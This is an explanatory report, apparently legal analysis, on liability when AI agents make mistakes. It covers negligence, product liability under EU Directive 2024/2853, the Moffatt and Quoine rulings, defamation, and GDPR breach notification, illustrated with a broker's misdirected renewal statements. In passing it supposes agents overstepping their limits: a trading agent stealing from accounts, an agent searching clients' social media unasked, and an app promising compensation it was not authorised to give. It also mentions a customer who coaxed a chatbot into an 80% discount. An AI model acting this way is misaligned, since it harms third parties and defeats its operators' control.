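Agents sometimes fail in ways nobody expected, but this is a weaker defense than it might seem, because courts generally consider whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

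The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. He won his case because a lamp can obviously burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

IMDA's paper applies the same reasoning to a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. On this view, the broker could have foreseen the harm because any office manager knows that an automated mailing might send clients the wrong documents. It did not need to predict that its agent would shift the attachments by one row.

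The type of harm isn't always easy to separate from how it happened. A defendant would describe the harm narrowly, as theft by a trading program, and a claimant broadly, as financial loss. The UKJT's exception for unforeseeable "acts of the kind in question" allows this dispute because it refers to acts rather than harm. If courts define the kind of act narrowly, companies would regain some of the protection they lose under *Hughes*.

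When an agent makes an ordinary office error, though, foreseeability will rarely be the main obstacle to a claim, because people have long made the same mistakes, such as sending letters to the wrong address or entering the wrong figures. Claimants are more likely to fail because their loss is purely financial or because nobody was careless.

### Suing the vendor or the model developer

A claim against the vendor can help the outsider if the deployer took proper care or has no money, but the vendor's relationship with the outsider is more distant. IMDA's group thought it foreseeable that a vendor's carelessness could harm third parties. The difficulty was whether the relationship was close enough for the vendor to owe them a duty, since a duty to everyone its agent might affect would be a duty to the world at large. Some members replied that companies with more control over an agent ought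 to have in mind the people it might harm.

English law may favour claimants more when the vendor's product has a narrow purpose. In the UKJT's example of software that reads medical scans, the developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. The negligence claim by the broker's clients against the vendor looks weak, because the vendor had no relationship with them and their losses were not physical. The vendor could also point out that its agent's mistake was easy to detect.

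A vendor that issues updates to address known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty, which could discourage vendors from fixing their agents. A&O Shearman thinks other pressures will probably outweigh that effect, because failing to issue a useful update could itself be careless and would make harm more likely.

The company that trained the underlying model may not know that a customer will use it to send insurance documents. The UKJT thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. The broker's clients would therefore have little prospect of recovering from the developer, unless it was also the vendor.

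American claimants have made some progress against vendors by other routes. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because it suggests that a vendor can be directly liable, not only the business using its software.

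The ruling let the claims go ahead without deciding whether Workday had discriminated. It depended on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. No obvious equivalent covers a misdirected insurance statement, so *Mobley* would be of little use to the broker's clients.

A claimant might also argue under product liability law that an agent was defective because it did not ask for human approval before an important action. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a claim that treated a chatbot app as a product, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) recounts. But that case concerned the death of a 14-year-old, and American courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial loss under product liability law.

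In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it probably doesn't apply to software on its own. The Act covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software. Even if the review leads to the Act covering agents, the broker's clients wouldn't benefit unless the Act also covered their kind of loss.

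### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. The company that develops the software counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless, which avoids much of the argument about testing and supervision.

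The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain losses, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble states that pure economic loss and privacy infringements should not "by themselves trigger liability". It also leaves compensation for data leaks to data protection law.

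The table applies these limits to some invented mistakes, on the assumption that a defect in the agent caused each of them.

| What happens to the outsider | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient falls ill after a clinic's agent records the wrong dose | Yes | Personal injury |
| A photo shop's agent deletes a customer's only copies of family pictures, which cost €300 to recover | Yes | Destruction of private data |
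| The same customer has a free backup of the pictures | Probably not | No material loss |
| An accountant's agent deletes a self-employed client's business records | No | Data used for professional purposes |
| The broker's agent sends a client's health details to a stranger | No | Privacy infringement |
| A client of the broker loses €9,000 because of a wrong expiry date | No | Pure economic loss |

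The two main kinds of harm in the broker case, a leaked email and a financial loss, are therefore not enough for a claim under the directive. The burst pipe does not change the last row, because the agent's defect did not damage the client's house. Both groups of clients can still use other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

A claim under the directive would normally be against the vendor rather than the broker. If a vendor builds a commercial agent from free software that volunteers supplied outside any business, the vendor is liable for defects in that software too. A deployer that builds its own agent may count as the manufacturer, since the rules can also cover products a business puts into service without selling them.

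The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the final act, *Liability for defective products* (2024). They would ordinarily not cover an agent that a business bought and started using in November 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. An outsider has to sue a private company under that national law, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, even the patient with the wrong dose may have to rely on older rules.

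## Who answers when an agent gives out wrong information?

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket, later bought another for the journey home, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay.

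### A customer believes the agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated wrong information from an agent as negligent misrepresentation, which English lawyers usually call negligent misstatement. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

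Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and held the airline responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

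Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what he had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

The ruling is better known than its legal weight justifies. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains that the tribunal is an online body that decides claims of up to C$5,000. Courts do not have to follow its decisions. Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal held no oral hearing. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and did not submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Rivers therefore never examined why the chatbot got the rule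 wrong, or even whether it used a language model. An airline that produced its testing records and its terms might do better in a similar case.

Few later decisions have tested Moffatt's reasoning. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care*, an article for English barristers, describes Moffatt as apparently the only authority directly on point. The closest to a contrary ruling comes from China. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a man asked an AI app about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the judgment is final.

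The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and spent money because of the answer. The Chinese user asked a general-purpose app about a campus its developer did not run, and the court found that the answer had not affected his decisions. He would also have failed the test applied to Moffatt, because he had lost nothing. The rulings differ over the promise of compensation. The Hangzhou court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised this one to make promises for the company. A shop that installs an agent to answer questions about returns would find it harder to argue that it never authorised the agent to discuss them.

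### When the business has to keep the promise

Common-law countries have a separate rule for promises, called apparent authority. If a business leads outsiders to reasonably believe that someone may speak for it, the business is bound by what that person agrees to, even if it had privately forbidden the deal. Frankfurt Kurnit expect outsiders to make this argument about AI agents that businesses put on their websites.

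A claim based on apparent authority can be worth more to a customer than one for negligent misstatement. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that she can return a €200 coat within 60 days, when the limit is 30, and she brings it back on day 45. If the agent had apparent authority, the shop owes her €200 even if it had tested the agent carefully. If she can claim only for misstatement, she has to show that the shop was careless and that the false answer cost her money, for instance because she would otherwise have returned the coat in time.

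Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, since the business chooses and controls the chatbot while the customer can't tell which promises it has authorised. The article's main example, from an anonymous Reddit post, is less persuasive. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking a small British company's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who has to push that hard probably suspects that the company would not approve, and apparent authority protects only customers who reasonably believe the chatbot is authorised to make the promise.

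Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that English courts have yet to decide whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. The UKJT expects them to be practical and, according to Slaughter and May, thinks a court would probably treat what a chatbot tells customers on a business's website as the business's own statement.

### Where the carelessness lies

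A customer who claims for misstatement still has to prove carelessness, and the UKJT's approach to this is stricter than the Canadian tribunal's. The UKJT suggests that courts should look for careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, instead of judging the output itself. Rivers had no evidence about such decisions. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page, and from the airline's failure to explain it.

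The difference matters most to customers of careful businesses. An agent that gets 0.6% of typical questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 500 test questions correctly. If 10,000 customers then ask similar questions, about 60 could get a wrong answer, and under the UKJT's approach some of them might have no claim in negligence.

Customers who, like Moffatt, bought something from a company because of its false statement may find it easier to claim in England. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the company has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, so the customer doesn't have to investigate how the company tested its agent.

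### How far a disclaimer helps

A warning can help a business by showing that the business never vouched for the agent's answers, or by making it unreasonable for a customer to rely on them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to tell users that the chatbot is AI and that its output may be wrong. The UKJT thinks that someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or having a belief about whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

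A business that uses an agent to answer customer questions is in a weaker position, since it invites people to rely on the answers. Wong compares such a chatbot to a human adviser and thinks it would be odd if someone who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee could escape all responsibility with a general disclaimer. He expects English courts to consider everything the provider has told users about what the chatbot is for. Moffatt offers some support, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, but he did not decide what effect a clear disclaimer would have had.

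A specific warning should work better than a general one. If the shop's agent adds "only our staff can approve a return after 30 days", the customer knows which answer to distrust. A line at the bottom of the page saying that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell her which answers to check. Statutes also limit what a business can disclaim. Under English law, a term that excludes liability for financial harm caused by carelessness must generally be reasonable, or fair if the customer is a consumer. Singapore has similar laws, and IMDA's working group there worried that unless disclaimers had to stop somewhere, every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility and leave the risk with the end user.

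### The client who lost €9,000

The broker's uninsured client could not have taken a €9,000 claim to the tribunal that decided Moffatt, because the amount is well above its limit, but the same test fits the claim. The broker probably owed the client a duty of care, the date was false, and a modest spot check would probably have caught the error. Relying on the date was also reasonable, since a renewal statement exists to tell clients when they need to act. A footer saying that AI had prepared the statement would probably not make that reliance unreasonable.

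The broker's best defences concern reliance and loss. If the insurer had sent its own reminder with the right date, the broker could argue that the client knew the right date. The broker also noticed its errors after three hours. If its correction reached the client in time to renew and the client ignored it, the broker could argue that the client's inaction caused the loss. The claim would fail if the client had already decided not to renew, or if the renewed policy would not have covered the damage.

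Even a successful claim might recover less than €9,000. Damages should put the client in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but they would then have paid for the insurance. If the premium was €500 and the policy had a €250 deductible, the broker would owe €8,250.

Apparent authority would probably not help the client claim from the insurer, because the insurer did nothing to suggest that the broker's agent could extend the policy. But in *Software Solutions Partners*, an English tax case from 2007, insurers had agreed to let brokers issue policies automatically through a shared program, and the court held that an insurer was bound by such a policy even while unaware of it. A letter with the wrong date on it isn't a policy, but a renewal that the broker's agent issued through a system like that might leave the client properly insured.

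### An agent agrees to the wrong price

When an agent agrees to a mistaken price, the customer may gain. The leading case on contracts that computers make with each other is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the offers to trade on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to its trading program. The program then could not read prices on other exchanges, and the offers on Quoine's exchange gradually dwindled.

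On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from this thin market that two customers might be unable to repay ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was another trader, B2C2, whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

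Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the rule of unilateral mistake, a court can set a contract aside if one side made a mistake about its terms and the other side knew. Computers had made these contracts without human involvement, so nobody knew anything about them at the time. Four of the five judges therefore looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They considered whether he had known, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of it.

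Boonen passed this test because he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had not planned for the exchange to fail. The majority also held that the two customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them. The court left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

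Lord Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the court, disagreed. He would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" was good evidence of that. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, partly because nobody suggested that this would hurt anyone, apart from B2C2 losing its windfall.

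A hypothetical example shows who bears the loss under each approach. A hotel means to charge €120 a night, but its agent quotes a different price when selling 50 room-nights to a travel agency's agent. Nobody sees the deal until the next day.

| Price the hotel's agent quotes | Majority in *Quoine* | Mance's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| €12 a night | The hotel loses €5,400, unless the agency's programmer meant to exploit such mistakes | The hotel can cancel, and the agency loses a bargain |
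| €1,200 a night | The agency overpays by €54,000, unless the hotel's programmer meant to exploit such mistakes | The agency can cancel |
| €100 a night | The hotel receives €1,000 less than it wanted | The same, because €100 is not an obvious error |

The second row matters most to outsiders because the travel agency pays for a mistake by the hotel's agent. The dissent would protect it, but only against a glaring error. If the agency had used a human buyer, a court could consider what that person knew. Someone who books hotels for a living would recognise €12 as a mistake, so the hotel would have a good chance of getting out of the deal.

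### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the rule?

The majority's test depended on both sides' programs being deterministic. Because the same input always produced the same output, Boonen's intentions were a reasonable guide to what B2C2's program would do. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, thinks this made *Quoine* a relatively easy case about mistake. The trial judge had already expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

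An agent built on a language model may choose a price or a tactic that no programmer considered. If the travel agency tells its agent to "get the best rate", nobody has written a rule about accepting €12. The knowledge of the staff who trained the model, the vendor's engineers and the employee who wrote the instruction might count, but probably none of them thought about this hotel. IMDA's working group worried that businesses would use this to disclaim liability by arguing that the agent had behaved unexpectedly. The group also had doubts about the dissent's approach, because traders would not know which deals were safe until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable.

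The majority's test leaves some room to adapt because it also covers what the person running the program learns later. If an agency discovers that its agent is profiting from other people's pricing errors and keeps it running for that reason, the agency could lose those bargains, though this helps only if somebody notices what the agent is doing.

A model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under such a law, the hotel could not deny that the €12 offer was its own, but it might still argue that the offer was a mistake. The attribution rule does not settle whether that argument should succeed. A model law has no force until a country adopts it.

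Businesses can avoid some of these disputes by contract. IMDA's paper describes a company whose agents buy goods all week and whose staff review the purchases only afterwards. The company might insist on a right to cancel any purchase within a week. That protects it from its agents' mistakes, but the supplier can't be sure a sale is final until the week is over, and a small supplier may have little power to refuse.

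### An agent says something false about a stranger

A stranger whom an agent describes falsely hasn't relied on the statement, so a claim for negligent misstatement doesn't suit them. In England they may be able to sue for defamation, which has the large advantage over negligence that they generally don't have to prove anyone was careless. They do have to prove that the defendant published the statement to at least one other person, and that it caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A business has to show actual or likely serious financial loss. The defendant can avoid liability by proving that the statement was true or by establishing another defence.

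The difficulty with agents is deciding who published the statement. In its draft, the UKJT considered whether the creator of an autonomous AI system was a "primary" publisher, which creates the statement, or a "secondary" one, which only spreads it and has more protection. The final version dropped that distinction. According to Mishcon de Reya, a person is now likely to count as a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. That is more likely if they reviewed the text first, or deliberately used AI to publish statements to the public in the course of their business.

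A business that has set up an agent to publish in its name gains little by skipping human review, even though an employee who approves a false statement helps to publish it. A reviewer might also catch the error. Responsibility for private emails is less clear. If a wholesaler's agent wrongly tells one supplier that a café does not pay its bills, the statement is not made to the public. But the wholesaler gave the agent its email account and the job of writing to suppliers, so a court would probably find that it had authorised the message.

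Enyo Law reports that a clear warning that text is AI-generated and may contain errors can also affect what the words mean to a reader and whether they do serious harm. The café's supplier receives an ordinary business email, which probably has no such warning.

Some businesses have gone to court after discovering automated statements about them that they considered false. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel, Germany, held the operator of a company-information website liable after its software wrongly reported that a business faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court rejected the operator's argument that it was not liable because the process was automatic and no person had been involved. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-written search summary. The company alleged that it had lost customers because the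 summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.

Defamation law may not help a person with a false entry in a lender's database, even if they find out about it. English law can protect a lender that honestly passes information to somebody with a legitimate interest in it, even if the information is wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is more useful for this kind of mistake. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data without delay.

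If a lender's agent marks a repaid debt as unpaid, the borrower can ask for a copy of their data, normally free of charge, and demand a correction without showing that the lender was careless or that the entry harmed their reputation. The lender must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the wrong entry, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These rights protect only living people, so in the café's case they would cover only data about its owner as an individual. The borrower also has to suspect an error before asking, which may not happen until another lender has turned them down.

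## Is a misdirected email a data breach, and who must be told?

A misdirected email is a personal data breach under EU law if it shows personal data to someone who should not have it. Article 4(12) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) defines a breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. The word "accidental" covers honest mistakes, whether a clerk or an AI agent makes them.

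Regulators apply the term "breach of security" to more than hacking. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) include incidents that arise from an organisation's own handling of data. They distinguish between breaches of confidentiality (the wrong person sees the data), integrity (the data changes by mistake) and availability (the organisation loses the data or access to it). A misdirected message is a breach of confidentiality. In one of the EDPB's examples, a stranger tells a company that they have accidentally received a customer's data and supplies proof, which the EDPB treats as clear evidence of a breach.

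Not every violation of the GDPR is a breach in this sense. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, notes that a company can process data unlawfully without any security incident. If an agent sends a newsletter to customers who had unsubscribed, it may break the law, but each customer sees only their own address, so there is probably no breach to report. There is also no breach to report if a wholesaler's agent emails a café's secret price list to a competitor, provided the list contains no personal data.

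A wrong record about a person can also be a breach. A lender's agent that marks a repaid debt as unpaid has accidentally altered personal data, which affects the data's integrity. The broker's 25 wrong expiry dates are harder to classify. If the agent overwrote the dates in the broker's files, it altered personal data in the same way. If the files are correct and only the letters are wrong, a client could argue that the agent altered the data while transmitting it, but a regulator might see this as a violation of the accuracy principle rather than a security failure.

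### Who is the controller when a vendor's agent sends the email?

The GDPR gives most of the duties after a breach to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. In the broker case, the broker is the controller because it decided to send renewal statements to its clients. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers is a processor because it handles the data on the broker's behalf. If the vendor passes the statements to a model developer's servers, the developer will usually be a further processor. A vendor that only sells software for the broker to run on the broker's own computers, and never handles the client data, is probably neither a controller nor a processor.

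The agent can't hold either role because it is not a legal person, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in its summary of the ICO's views.

Article 28 of the GDPR allows the broker to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security and compliance. The broker's contract with the vendor must require the vendor to follow the broker's documented instructions, help the broker meet its duties after a breach and allow audits. The vendor needs the broker's written authorisation to bring in the model developer, and remains fully liable to the broker if the developer fails to meet its data protection obligations.

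The requirement to follow documented instructions is hard to apply to software that interprets a sentence of plain English. If the broker's instruction was "send every client their renewal statement", the agent plainly departed from it by sending other people's statements. Under Article 28(10), a processor that infringes the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, and would then have its own duty to notify the authority and the people affected.

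The vendor probably doesn't become a controller in the broker case. The purpose was still the broker's, and nobody at the vendor decided to send clients' statements to strangers. Article 82, on compensation, makes processors liable when they act outside or contrary to the controller's instructions. That wording would make little sense if every departure from instructions turned a processor into a controller.

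Article 28(10) fits better if the vendor has set up the agent to copy clients' health details to improve its own product, because the vendor has then chosen a purpose of its own. If the broker instead asks the agent to chase late payments, and the agent searches clients' social media pages for their phone numbers, neither company has chosen that method. The broker could argue that the vendor built an agent that picks its own methods, and the vendor could reply that "determining" requires a decision by a person or company. A court might look at what the vendor designed the agent to do and what the vendor told the broker. If the vendor had advertised the searches and the broker had switched them on, the broker would have trouble blaming the vendor.

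The ICO acknowledges that these roles are hard to assign and describes its January 2026 report on agents as "early thoughts". A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO's report was the first on the topic by a data protection regulator and is not formal guidance. The report is still a useful indication of what the UK regulator might ask after a breach.

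The ICO also found that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. Its examples of poorly implemented systems include agents connected to databases they don't need, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. The broker should likewise expect to be asked why the statements contained health details. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the data necessary for each purpose. If clients didn't need those details in the letter to renew, leaving them out would have made the mistake much less harmful.

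### When does the business become "aware"?

A controller that has to notify the authority must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the broker's agent sent the statements at 9 a.m. on Monday and the staff noticed at noon, the 72 hours would end at noon on Thursday. The period would start when the staff noticed even if that was three weeks later.

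The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may investigate briefly before the notification period starts. In one EDPB example, a customer phones a bank to say they have received someone else's monthly statement, and the bank establishes within 24 hours that a breach has occurred.

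Evidence from outside can shorten that period. If a client forwards a stranger's statement to the broker at 9.40 a.m. and an employee reads it, the broker can hardly claim that it knew nothing until noon. That difference matters little against a three-day deadline. But if the message sits for a fortnight in a shared mailbox while its owner is on holiday, the broker may have to explain why it didn't act.

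An agent's log that records 400 successful deliveries doesn't reveal the mistake, as in the Bee Cheng Hiang case. A more detailed log might list each recipient with the name of the attached file, so that anyone who read three lines would see the problem. The GDPR doesn't settle whether a business is aware of what its unread logs contain. Under the EDPB's test it probably isn't, because it has no degree of certainty about something that none of its people knows.

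The broker could still be at fault if nobody read the log. The EDPB suggests using software that analyses logs and raises alerts, and treats the ability to detect breaches promptly as an essential part of security. If the software had raised an alert at 9.05 a.m. and nobody had looked at it for a month, an authority could find that the broker had notified too late or that its security was inadequate. Without the security duty, a business could postpone its notification deadline by switching off its checks.

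Some agents may notice their own errors. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking told its user. If the broker's agent messages an employee that the attachments seem to be one row out, the employee should open a few of them immediately. The same warning wouldn't help if it appeared only in a technical log, so a business that wants to meet its deadline should have the agent alert a person.

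The vendor may discover the mistake first, perhaps because other customers report the same fault. It must then tell the broker without undue delay. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours, but the EDPB recommends prompt notice, with details added later. The vendor doesn't need to assess the risk before telling the broker, and the broker normally counts as aware once it has been told. If the same fault has affected 200 businesses, the vendor must notify each of them.

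Businesses have found the awareness test difficult to apply even without AI agents. Some organisations notify every incident as soon as they suspect a breach, and others report minor cases because they fear a fine if they misjudge the risk, according to a 2020 contribution to the European Commission's review of the GDPR cited by CIPL, a privacy think tank.

### How serious does the mistake have to be?

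The controller must record every breach. It must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. It must inform the people affected only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them.

The table below lists six honest mistakes, all taken from the EDPB's worked examples. The first is from *Personal data breaches* (2025), the board's short guide for organisations.

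| Mistake | Notify the authority? | Inform the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty spreadsheet shows a human insurance agent data on about two dozen customers who are not his, and he reports it and deletes the file | No | No |
| A shop swaps two customers' shoe orders and packing slips | No | Not required, but the shop needs their help to correct the mistake |
| A list of 15 people on a course, two of them lactose intolerant, goes to 15 former participants | No | No |
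| A machine puts two policyholders' car insurance letters in one envelope | Yes | No |
| Data on a large number of students goes to a mailing list with more than 1,000 recipients | Yes | Depends on the data and the possible consequences |
| An employment office attaches the details of more than 60,000 jobseekers, including social security numbers, to an email | Yes | Yes |

The car insurance letter shows that even a small disclosure can require a report. It revealed one person's date of birth, vehicle registration number and insurance rates to one stranger, with no health or bank details. The recipient would probably throw it away, but might post it online or contact the policyholder. That risk was enough to require the insurer to notify the authority, but not the policyholder.

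The EDPB also allows a controller to consider whether it can trust the recipient, as it might a regular supplier whose procedures it knows. Trust can reduce the risk enough that no notification is necessary, although the controller must still record the breach. The insurance agent in the first example was bound by professional secrecy and confirmed in writing that he had deleted the file. The broker's clients have no such obligation, and the broker knows little about how each of them treats other people's letters.

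The risk also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each client has a 1% chance of showing the wrong statement to somebody else. With 400 statements, the chance that at least one is shown to someone else is about 98%. For the 60 with health details, it is about 45%.

CEDPO (2021), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, surveyed some of its members and found that controllers had reached different conclusions about whether to report the same mistake, an email with recipients' addresses in the "cc" field instead of "bcc". Most of the associations named data sent by mistake as the most frequently reported type of incident. The EDPB advises controllers to notify if in doubt.

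The broker should notify the authority by noon on Thursday, because its mistake affected 400 people, exposed some of their health details and sent every statement to a stranger. Its notice must describe what happened, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and the remedial measures, and name a contact. The broker can send what it knows so far on Monday and add the rest later. According to the EDPB, there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

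### What changes for the 60 clients with health details?

The broker almost certainly has to inform these clients directly. The EDPB considers damage such as discrimination or loss of reputation likely when a breach involves health data. The lactose example is an exception, and the broker could perhaps argue that a client's old sports injury is just as harmless. But it would have to make and defend that judgment for each client, so writing to all 60 is cheaper and safer.

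The broker owes this duty to the 60 people whose details the statements contain, who are mostly not the people who received them. Because the agent shifted every attachment by one row, the broker can work out who received each statement. The notice must explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences might be and what the broker is doing about it. The EDPB recommends sending it as a separate message, since a client might overlook a warning in a newsletter. Staff should check the recipients before sending it, especially if they use the same agent, because another shift would tell the wrong people that their health details had leaked.

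Article 34 of the GDPR contains three exceptions. The broker doesn't have to inform people if it had made the data unreadable to strangers, for instance by encrypting each attachment with a password known only to the right client. It is also excused if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. Asking the recipients to delete the statements probably isn't enough, since the broker can't check whether they have. If individual notices would take disproportionate effort, the broker can make a public announcement instead, but emailing 60 of the 400 clients it has just written to would take little effort.

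It is less clear whether the broker must inform the other 340 clients. If their statements show only the insured address and the premium, the risk may not be high, and the broker need not inform them, though the authority can disagree and order it to. In practice they will all hear about the mistake, because the broker has to ask each of the 400 recipients to delete a stranger's statement. It would be odd to send that request without admitting that the client's own statement also went to the wrong person.

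A breach notice is more useful for some kinds of data than for others. A customer whose password has leaked can change it, and one whose bank details have leaked can watch their account. A client whose neighbour now knows about their depression can do very little except seek compensation, though they will know why the neighbour is behaving differently.

The breach rules might not help the client who lost €9,000. If the wrong expiry date appeared only in the letter, and the broker treats it as an inaccuracy rather than a breach, Articles 33 and 34 don't require a warning. The broker's duty to take care of its clients is a strong reason to correct the date quickly, but the broker has no 72-hour deadline and doesn't have to report the error to an authority.

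The broker must record the facts of the breach, its effects and the steps taken in response, whether or not it notifies anyone. The EDPB also recommends recording why the controller decided not to notify. The authority can ask to see these records. For a minor misdirected email, this record may be the only trace of the mistake, and the person whose data the email exposed may never learn that the record exists.

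### Fines

A breach does not automatically lead to a fine. The EDPB explains that a breach is not necessarily an infringement of the GDPR, since even a business with good security can make a mistake. But poor security and failure to notify are separate infringements, and an authority can penalise a business for both.

Article 83 of the GDPR caps fines for violating the rules on security, processors and notification at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap rises to €20 million or 4% for violating the basic principles, which include keeping personal data accurate and secure. If linked operations violate several provisions, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious violation.

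These limits are a poor guide to what a small business would pay. For a broker with a turnover of €2 million, 2% is €40,000, so the legal maximum is the higher figure, €10 million. But any fine must be proportionate, and the authority has to consider the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, whether the business was negligent and whether it reported the breach itself. The last factor gives the broker a reason to report a breach before a client complains.

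A fine under Article 83 goes to the state, not to the clients, who have to bring separate claims for compensation. The fine therefore adds to the broker's costs without reducing outsiders' losses.

### The proposed change to 96 hours

The European Commission has proposed relaxing the notification rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It published the draft on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a deadline of 96 hours instead of 72, a focus on higher-risk incidents and a common EU form for reports. According to TrustArc, a privacy software company, businesses would have to report a breach to the authority only if it posed a high risk to people, which is the current test for informing those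 people.

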